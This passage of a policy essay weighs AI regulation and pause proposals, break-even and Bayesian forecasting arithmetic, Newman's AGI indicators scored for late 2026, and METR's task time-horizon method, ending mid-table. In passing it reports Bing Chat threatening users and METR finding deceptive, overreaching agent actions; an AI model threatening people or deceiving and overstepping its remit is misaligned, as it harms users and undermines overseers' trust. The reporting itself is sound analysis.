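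On cooperation, Swoboda and colleagues point to the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in AI development, which no leading laboratory joined. The letter had no legal force, so this is weak evidence about what governments could enforce, but the companies' own willingness to stop remains doubtful. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for pacing the most advanced development but called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", as Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. This is a kind of checkpoint, but the company itself would decide when it had reached it. An if-then commitment, which sets out beforehand what observation will trigger what measure, would leave less to such judgments.

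### The harm that early restrictions can do

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose early restrictions because they expect AI to be a normal technology. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word does not mean unimportant. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that economic change will be slow and that people will remain in control of AI. If they are right, policies designed to contain a superintelligence would do damage, because such policies concentrate control of AI among a few people and companies. Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about how powerful people and companies will use it.

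The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, called this one of the wisest pieces of writing on AI, and then asked what would follow if it were wrong. Thompson thinks AI's dangers could justify "extraordinary" regulation that stops companies from selling certain products. In a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan reply by giving three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

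- It restricts people because of harm that somebody anticipates, not harm that has happened.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of these marks an intervention has, the stronger its justification should be. Voluntary testing before a model's release ranks low on their scale, and they consider export controls on chips modest. Requiring a licence for each new model would rank much higher.

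They argue mainly against nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It has been somewhat enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, since the core techniques are public and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are at most months behind the best. Restrictions would therefore delay access by only a few months, and a government that wanted a longer delay would have to keep tightening them. A single leak or a cheaper training method could then undo the restrictions when nobody had prepared other defences.

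Kapoor and Narayanan also cite an earlier case of restrictions that turned out badly. The US government restricted exports of encryption software because it feared criminals would use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

These arguments leave room for governments to act. A review in the law journal Jotwell points out that they don't count against laws on the harm that present AI does, such as deepfakes. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to spend money on resilience now. They propose using AI to test the security of hospitals, schools and power grids, paying people who report software flaws, screening orders for synthetic biology and tracking dangerous materials. These measures help against attackers whether or not the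 attackers use AI.

*AI as Normal Technology* divides such policies into four groups. Three are "no regret" policies that should help whatever AI turns out to be. They include protecting the free press, funding research on risks, building expertise in government, and setting up early warning systems. The fourth promotes competition and open releases of models. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend it more cautiously because it could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they want governments to be readier to change course if AI develops differently.

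Thompson's question matters most for this fourth group. The 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so if a government changed course, the models that companies had already released would remain available. A government can lift a restriction, as the encryption case shows, but governments do not always give powers back, and Kapoor and Narayanan fear that they would permanently expand their control over what people may build and publish.

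A delay of a few months may also be more valuable than it seems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a short delay can give defenders time to prepare. If AI began to speed up its own development, systems built a few months apart could differ greatly in ability. *AI as Normal Technology* rejects that scenario, so the strength of its argument against nonproliferation depends partly on the disputed forecast.

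As Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, a practical weakness of resilience is that governments have neglected it. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company by order. When they wrote their 2026 reply, they had seen no concrete action from the US federal government even on transparency and protection for safety researchers, which people on both sides support.

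### How much evidence to demand

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill and said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that a government that demands too much of it before acting may never get it.

Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the disaster of 1986. If every launch had carried a 10% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 39% chance of nine successes in a row (0.9⁹).

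Industries have also used calls for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor testified to the US Congress that it should not act on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". These cases show that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but they don't show that Newsom or anyone else is doing so now. Ozone depletion is a closer precedent for AI, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and their prediction prompted people to look for it.

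*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of information can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing information.

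They propose 15 goals of this kind. One is for governments to set up institutes that study AI risks and evaluate systems. Nine are duties for developers of the most advanced systems. Developers would register each system, describe its scale and intended uses, assess its risks, have an independent party assess them too, report on how they plan to reduce them, monitor the system after release, and document its security, its computing resources and any procedure for shutting it down. Under two more goals, authorities would see these documents in full and the public would see redacted versions, and courts could compare a company's documents with those of its peers. The last three are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reporting of serious incidents.

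Critics could object that this is a lot of paperwork. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most burdensome parts, although that is little evidence of how heavy the burden would be for a smaller developer. Critics could also object that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded lawmakers, and that evidence-based policy should work this way.

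People who disagree on most other questions about AI support many of these measures. Narayanan and Kapoor also want transparency rules, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarizes what AI researchers around the world agree on, recommends that policymakers seek more transparency and evidence from the leading developers. According to the 2026 safety report, China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce such measures since January 2025.

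The harder disagreement is over who has to prove what. Bengio wants "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about", because the possible losses are so large. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on whoever wants to restrict others, since a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a government that cannot rule out a catastrophe has good reason to study and prepare for it, but must still show that a particular restriction would help.

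### The break-even probability

A simple calculation shows how the case for acting depends on a measure's cost. Suppose a measure costs C and would prevent a loss of L, which would otherwise happen with probability p. The measure is worth taking if p × L is greater than C, or

p > C / L

If C is 1 and L is 20, the measure is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above 5%. If the measure prevents the loss only a quarter of the time, the threshold rises to 20%.

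To see how much the timing of AGI matters, we can split p into the chance that AGI arrives while the measure is in force and the chance that it then causes the loss. In the table, L is 20 and the second chance is one in four, a figure chosen purely for illustration.

| Cost of the measure | Break-even probability of the loss | Chance of AGI needed to justify the measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 2% |
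| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 3 | 15% | 60% |
| 6 | 30% | Not worth taking even if AGI is certain |

Evidence that AGI is near therefore matters most for measures of moderate cost. The cheapest measure is worth taking under almost any forecast, and the most expensive isn't worth taking under any. If it stayed in force until 2039, the measure that costs 1 would just break even under the forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who give AGI about a 20% chance by then.

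Narayanan and Kapoor reject basing policy on estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, but no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. The costs and benefits are just as uncertain. Bengio agrees that such probabilities are not enough to drive policy on their own, but considers them a useful signal. In a survey from December 2023, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause harm on the scale of extinction. Bengio argues that 5% is far too high to dismiss as a version of Pascal's wager, in which an enormous loss justifies action however improbable it is.

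The objection is a good one against precise answers, but the threshold can still be useful to someone who has no precise probability, because it is often enough to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold. If estimates range from 1% to 50%, all of them justify the measure that costs 0.1, but the range doesn't settle whether the other measures are justified.

The formula also omits any harm caused by the measure itself. If a badly written rule is expected to cause harm of H, the threshold becomes (C + H) / L. In the original example, an H of 1 doubles the threshold from 5% to 10%. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nonproliferation makes catastrophe more likely, no probability is high enough to justify it.

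Irreversible decisions need separate treatment because the ability to decide differently later has a value of its own, which a one-off calculation leaves out. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974, as *Metis AI* (2026) explains. This value counts against both rules that are hard to repeal and the release of a model that nobody can recall. In climate policy, according to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of fast tipping points favour early action. If the evidence dilemma describes AI correctly, AI is closer to the second case.

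Finally, waiting can teach people something. Suppose that a government which waits will find out for certain whether the loss is coming, and that t is the chance that it finds out early enough for the measure still to work. Then

value of acting now = p × L − C

value of waiting = p × t × (L − C)

A government that waits for evidence that AGI is near avoids the cost of acting if the danger isn't real, but suffers the loss if the danger is real and the warning comes too late. If acting costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20, and the danger has a 10% chance of being real, acting now has an expected net benefit of 1 (10% of 20, minus 1). Waiting has an expected net benefit of 1.9 (10% of 19) multiplied by the chance of a timely warning, so waiting is better if that chance is above about 53%.

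That chance is partly under the government's control. If it is only 40%, waiting is worth 0.76 and acting now is better. If reporting rules raised it to 80% but reduced the payoff by 0.1, waiting would be worth 1.52 − 0.1 = 1.42, which is better than acting now. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a similar point about companies deciding whether to adopt AI. Waiting keeps a company flexible but builds no capability, whereas a small trial lets it learn before it commits. The best argument for waiting to impose expensive restrictions therefore also supports introducing Casper and colleagues' reporting rules soon.

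### Kokotajlo and Erdil on what to do next

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They agreed on more than Patel had expected. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) writes that they disagreed mainly over the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. He puts Kokotajlo's estimate above 50% and Erdil's at around 20%, though Erdil himself said "maybe" 10–20% over the next three years.

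Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mostly over whether AI can keep improving itself without more chips or data. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident that better AI would use a fixed supply of chips efficiently enough to fit, say, ten years of progress into six months. Kokotajlo thinks that AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot.

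Both think even the lower probability is high enough for society to need a sensible plan. They also agree that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it may need a global treaty on superintelligence. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, while Lifland explains that Kokotajlo's group wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown.

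The waiting formula shows how they can agree on a plan but disagree about a pause. Suppose an intelligence explosion would cause a loss of 20 unless somebody took the measure in time. The table shows how likely a timely warning must be for waiting to be better than acting now.

| Chance of an intelligence explosion | Measure that costs 1 | Measure that costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 79% | 29% |
| 50% | 95% | 82% |

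For the cheaper measure, both forecasts favour acting now unless a timely warning is very likely. For the more expensive one, somebody at 20% can wait even if a warning is fairly unlikely, while somebody at 50% can wait only if there is a good chance of one. The gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil may be wider than this, because they also disagree about how well very capable AIs would treat people, and therefore about how likely an explosion is to end in a loss.

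A pause may be justified even if the probability that AGI is near is below 50%. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he argues that the leading companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he says, China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

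## Choosing indicators that could prove the claim wrong

A government that waits for evidence is relying on signs to appear in time and on people to recognize them. A good indicator is an observable fact that is more likely if AGI is near than if it is not. Many impressive facts about AI are poor indicators because they would be about as likely on a slow path to AGI as on a fast one.

### How far one sign should move a forecast

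Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive by a stated date. They choose an indicator that would appear 80% of the time if AGI is near and 40% of the time if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives the new probability once the sign appears:

P(near | sign) = P(sign | near) × P(near) / P(sign)

The probability that AGI is near and the sign appears is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the probability that AGI is far off and the sign appears is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. If the sign appears, the probability that AGI is near therefore rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.28), or 46%. If the sign does not appear, the same calculation gives 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.42), or 12.5%.

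The arithmetic is quicker with odds and a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

A probability of 30% means odds of 3 to 7. Seeing the sign has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, which changes the odds to 6 to 7. Not seeing it has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3, which changes them to 1 to 7. The sign's absence moves the forecast further than its presence here, so the sign is well suited to proving the claim wrong.

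The sign has a 52% chance of appearing, which would raise the probability of near AGI to 46%, and a 48% chance of not appearing, which would lower it to 12.5%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by the chance of each result, is the original 30%. So anyone who would count the sign's appearance as evidence for near AGI must also count its absence as evidence against it.

The 80% and the 40% are judgments that people can disagree about. Writing both down is still useful because it makes a forecaster consider how likely the sign would be to appear even if AGI were decades away.

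### Counting the same evidence twice

Three signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, together multiply the odds by eight only if they are independent of one another once we know whether AGI is near. In that case, they raise the 30% forecast to 77%. If the three signs are high scores on similar maths tests, a model that does well on one will do well on the others, so the second and third scores add nothing and the forecast should rise only to 46%.

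Most cases are in between. The ratio for a second sign has to be calculated given that the first has already appeared. If the second sign would follow the first 90% of the time when AGI is near and 75% of the time when it isn't, its ratio is 1.2, and seeing it raises the forecast only from 46% to 51%.

The same problem affects evidence from forecasts. Sarma and colleagues find the recent shift towards earlier AGI dates more convincing because expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. But they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they can make the same errors. Survey respondents and market bettors also read about the same AI results, so the three methods probably provide fewer than three independent pieces of evidence.

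### What makes an indicator useful

A useful indicator must have a likelihood ratio far from 1 and also appear early. If AI replaced most office workers, that would settle the argument, but too late to help anyone prepare. Sarma and colleagues think that even a yearly assessment would be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s.

An indicator has to be relevant and visible to people outside the AI companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) reports that participants in a discussion of AI and national security thought benchmarks were a poor way to assess strategic risk. They wanted to know whether systems could automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods or affect military outcomes. These abilities are more informative than test scores but harder for outsiders to measure.

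A good indicator is also hard to game. Sarma and colleagues describe two cases from the past two years that show how a score can mislead. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in a public ranking, and this version differed substantially from the one Meta released. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. OpenAI's access weakened the score as evidence, though it does not show that OpenAI trained on the answers. An unsolved maths problem is harder to game because it has no answer key.

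Finally, somebody has to write down beforehand which result would count against the claim. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet that does this, between Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. They chose ten tasks and a panel of judges. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

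At these stakes, Brundage needs a 20/22, or 91%, chance of winning to break even. In early 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him 17%. The result will therefore help show who was right, but it will come too late for anyone who has to decide in 2026.

Even a numerical threshold can be too vague. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between steps. Someone who had set a threshold of 80% without specifying the setup could now argue that Astra had met it or that it hadn't.

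### Newman's list, nearly two years later

In January 2025, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* listed nine public signs that would help distinguish between Steve Newman's fast and slow scenarios. In the slow scenario, the gains from larger models shrink. AI keeps getting better at well-defined problems with checkable answers, but agents disappoint, and tasks that take people more than a few hours prove especially difficult. In the fast scenario, AI companies find ways to generate the training data they need and extend their methods to messier work, and agents are widely used in 2026.

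Newman expected that, on a fast path to AGI, there would be major progress on many of the signs in 2025 and on "more or less all of them in 2026". 2026 is nearly over, and slow and unreliable progress on several of the signs would be strong evidence that AGI is not around the corner.

**Spending on data centres is still growing geometrically, so this indicator is met.** Global AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate listed in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice. Capacity is only a proxy for spending, but it could grow this fast on a flat budget only if chips became more than three times better value every year.

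**The indicator that scaling does not stall has been met.** Todd found in October 2026 that pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training a model, was still producing gains. This test is slightly looser than Newman's, which required a particular large model to be better in many areas at once.

**The indicator that reasoning would improve and spread to other kinds of problem has been partly met.** The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems. In September OpenAI announced that a stronger internal model had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Newman also wanted to see progress on tasks without clear right and wrong answers, but the evidence for that is much weaker, partly because such progress is hard to measure.

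**The indicator that AI works outside the chat window is partly met.** Newman's example was an AI searching a company's files for product details, brand guidelines and past campaign results, then drafting a marketing campaign. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well AI operates a computer, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, another test of agents. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* notes that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks. Some of the best attempts to measure performance on such tasks are odd experiments, including simulated vending machines and a real café where an AI manager deals with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

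**The indicator that people use agents widely has been partly met.** Newman expected agents to plan coherently for several hours. Todd reports that by April 2026 AI could complete software tasks that take a skilled person three hours with 80% reliability, eight months earlier than most forecasters had expected. There is less evidence of wide use. Todd puts the share of work tasks done with AI's help at 5.7% at the end of 2025, but this figure does not separate agents from ordinary chatbots.

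**The sign that people hand over longer and longer tasks has been partly met.** Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes AIs completing huge software engineering projects when the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. Newman's sign also required users to find the wait and the cost worthwhile, and the evidence on that is mostly anecdotal.

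**The indicator "adoption spreads beyond enthusiasts" has not been met.** Newman meant AI that could fit itself into a workplace as a new employee does. *Hyperproductivity* (Newman, 2025) described teams whose output reportedly rose every week, but these teams used AI aggressively and did not rely only on off-the-shelf tools, so the people were adapting to the AI. Todd saw no large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026.

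**It is unclear whether AI is making fewer silly mistakes and becoming harder to trick.** The deceptive and overreaching actions that METR reported in June 2026 are evidence against agents' reliability, but they don't measure how easily an outsider can fool them.

**It is unclear whether at least one major breakthrough is arriving each year.** Newman wanted new techniques as important as the one behind reasoning models, preferably including one that lets AI keep learning on the job. Todd names the same four drivers of progress as he did in March 2025, which suggests that AI has improved without such a technique. But Newman also counted steady progress that crosses a threshold and suddenly produces much greater abilities, and the advances in maths could qualify.

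The table adds how well each sign distinguishes Newman's two scenarios.

| Sign | December 2026 | Main current source | How well it separates fast from slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on data centres | Met | 80,000 Hours | Moderately: a pullback was possible in the slow scenario but not certain |
| Scaling | Met | Todd | Moderately: the slow scenario also had larger models, with smaller gains |
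| Reasoning | Partly met | AGI Society | Poorly for checkable problems, well for others |
| Work outside the chat window | Partly met | *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* | Well |
| Use of agents | Partly met | Todd | Well |
| Longer tasks | Partly met | Redwood Research | Well |
| Adoption beyond enthusiasts | Not met | Todd | Poorly: regulation and habit could delay it in both |
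| Robustness | Unclear | METR | Well |
| Yearly breakthroughs | Unclear | Todd | Well in principle, but hard to judge |

Only two of the nine signs in Newman's test for the fast path have clearly appeared, so the test has not been met. The slow scenario has also matched events poorly. In that scenario, AI would struggle with any task that takes a person more than a few hours, which turned out to be wrong for software that is easy to check.

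The most impressive results are among the least useful for choosing between the scenarios. Newman expected FrontierMath scores to keep rising in both the slow and fast scenarios, so a score of 97.6% has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The speed of improvement may be more informative, but Newman didn't say what scores to expect by 2026 in either scenario. Progress on long tasks is better evidence for the fast scenario. Progress on messy work would be better still, but the record is least clear there.

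The list also leaves a lot to the scorer's judgment. Newman set no figure for "widespread" adoption or for an "impressive" advance. A scorer who counted every partly met sign could report six out of nine, while a strict one would report two. Newman's definition of AGI is demanding: AI that can replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. The results so far are better evidence that AI will soon automate checkable work than that AGI in this sense is near.

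### What would change researchers' minds

Newman thought the most important sign was how much AI speeds up AI research, but left it off the public list because outsiders might not be able to see it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people closer to that work, researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere, in August and September 2025. Twenty-two of the interviews covered milestones or evidence that would considerably change the researcher's view.

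Coding ability came up most often, in eight interviews. A professor in China suggested that AI write 10,000 lines of code without an error, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a standard software library for building AI. Demonstrations that AI can do something at all, even if not yet reliably, came up in five interviews. One researcher wanted to see AI train a modest language model (7 billion parameters) almost entirely by itself. Others would look for a tenfold increase in researchers' productivity, or for AI that can judge whether a research idea is good.

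People who disagree about what limits AI research can interpret the same milestone differently. Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Fifteen of the 25 researchers distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Someone who thinks ideas are the bottleneck should barely change their view if AI writes 10,000 lines of perfect code, since it could do that whether or not it was close to replacing researchers. A doctoral student suggested a milestone that might persuade both camps: AI proposes a new method for the later stages of training and shows that it works on a large model.

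Several interviewees thought the evidence might stop being public. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. One forecaster would treat such secrecy as a sign of fast progress. It is probably only modest evidence, though, because companies also have ordinary reasons to hold a model back, such as a shortage of chips or fear that rivals will copy it.

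Field and colleagues did not choose the 182 researchers they invited at random, so the counts are a poor guide to opinion in the whole field. The interviews are more useful for showing that milestones tend to become less relevant to the danger as they are defined more precisely. For example, "AI improves itself" is close to the real concern but nearly impossible to test, whereas a threshold of 10,000 lines of code is easy to test but far from that concern. Using several concrete milestones that could fail for different reasons reduces this problem, as long as nobody counts them as independent.

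Some researchers have said publicly what would change their forecasts. According to the title of an essay listed by 80,000 Hours, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research would radically shorten his timeline if Anthropic's Mythos model really made the company's employees four times as productive. This is a good indicator in most respects, but Anthropic holds the data.

### What nobody is measuring well

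An April 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues found the same gap. They consider AI's contribution to AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains, but the best evidence on it is in companies' private records of who wrote which code, how many experiments agents ran and how often they failed. Much of what outsiders know comes from employees, who have reasons to emphasize how much AI helps. A company that was the only one to publish its records might help its competitors or attract regulators, so Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies agree on a standard format now and share the results later if governments need them.

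Public measures quickly stop being useful. The review's table of indicators showed the best models still well below expert level on FrontierMath, but five months later Astra had solved nearly all of the benchmark's Tier 4 problems. Sarma and colleagues want independent bodies to replace tests continually and keep some questions secret. Groups such as METR and the British and American government institutes already do part of this work, but they lack the money to keep up.

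They also propose two events that should make planners reconsider any assumption that AGI is far off. One is AI independently completing software projects that last several weeks, and the other is AI automating more than half of AI research. The first has arguably happened already for projects that are easy to check, if Redwood Research is right, but its definition leaves unclear whether those projects count. The second depends on whether "half" refers to hours, tasks or useful ideas, because AI could reach those thresholds years apart.

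### Moving the goalposts

People on both sides of the argument can avoid being wrong by changing the test. Marcus, in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, quotes Elon Musk's 2024 guess that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. By mid-2026 his date was the end of 2026, according to a table in *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*. People can also lower the standard for AGI. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

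Sceptics can raise their standard after AI meets it. In the discussion under Newman's list, one commenter argued that language models had not produced a single innovation. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open maths problems. A sceptic could reply that maths is a special case because proofs are easy to check. That reply is fair if the sceptic expected maths to be an exception beforehand, as Newman did in the slow scenario, but weak if they thought of it after the results came in.

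Changes of mood make this harder to notice. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, belief in near-term AGI spread through the AI world in early 2025 and reversed later that year, while AI kept getting steadily more useful. Newman wrote the list when that belief was near its peak. Writing a test down at least keeps it the same if the mood has changed by the time somebody scores it.

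Revising an indicator is sometimes right, since people do learn that a test was easier than it looked, but it can also erase evidence. In the earlier example, the sign had an 80% chance of appearing if AGI was near and a 40% chance if it wasn't. If a sceptic sees the sign and then decides it was 80% likely either way, the likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1, and the sign no longer favours either view. A believer can also erase the evidence when the sign fails to appear, by deciding it was only 40% likely even if AGI was near.

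Recording both percentages before the result is known makes either move visible. Similarly, *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* grades the main predictions of a well-known 2024 essay that forecast AGI by 2027, and lists the evidence that would reverse each grade. Marcus also kept to an agreed test, the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage, when he answered Huang's announcement in September.

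## Reading benchmark and task-length trends

The length of the tasks that AI can take over has some of the best public data of any sign on Newman's list. METR charts it as a "time horizon", which Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says the AI Futures Project has called "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The chart is easy to misread, and its newest points are the least certain.

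### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, where "length" means how long a skilled person takes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the measure because nobody could tell what benchmark scores meant in practice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group calculates it:

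1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and people review any that look like cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
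4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 80% gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/k)

If k is 1, an AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours and a 99% horizon of about 7 minutes. METR doesn't report the 99% figure because measuring it would require many more very short tasks.

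Task length is a sensible measure of difficulty because it predicts failure well. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that agents often have the skill for each step but struggle to string many steps together. A thousand one-hour maths problems therefore do not count as a thousand-hour task, since each can be solved separately.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. Their chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project. An employee who already knows the code could do the same work faster, so an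 eight-hour horizon represents less than a day of that employee's work.

### How fast the horizon is growing

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced a suite of 170 tasks with one of 228 and recalculated the trend.

| Period | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old figures for the earliest models) | 3.6-fold |
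| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR's two task suites share most of their tasks and cover mostly the same models, yet the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth from the first suite to the second. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, and an early GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. Some of the apparent speed of AI progress therefore depends on which tasks METR includes.

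Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found another distortion. For AI, tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard as those that take 30, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models crossed this easy stretch after GPT-4, which probably makes progress since 2023 look faster than it was. But the easy stretch cannot explain the growth between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, which was all beyond it. The horizon rose from about 1 hour to about 12 in that time, doubling every three to four months.

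The Opus 4.6 figure has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the test was nearly saturated: the model could do almost all of its tasks. To find the task length at which an AI fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the AI fails. It had few, and people had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

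METR has since added much longer tasks and published new results in a November post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase each year. An earlier essay, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted that this pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a large share of computing budgets. These figures do not show that slowdown.

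### Extrapolating to a month of work

If the trend continues, the wait for any longer horizon is

time = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

A working month is about 167 hours. Reaching that from 5 hours, roughly the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, takes log₂(167 / 5) = 5.1 doublings, or about 35 months if the horizon doubles every 7 months and 20 months if it doubles every 4. The table repeats the calculation for two later models, counting from each model's release and taking a working week as 40 hours.

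| Starting point | Doublings needed | Month-long tasks, doubling every 7 months | Month-long tasks, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
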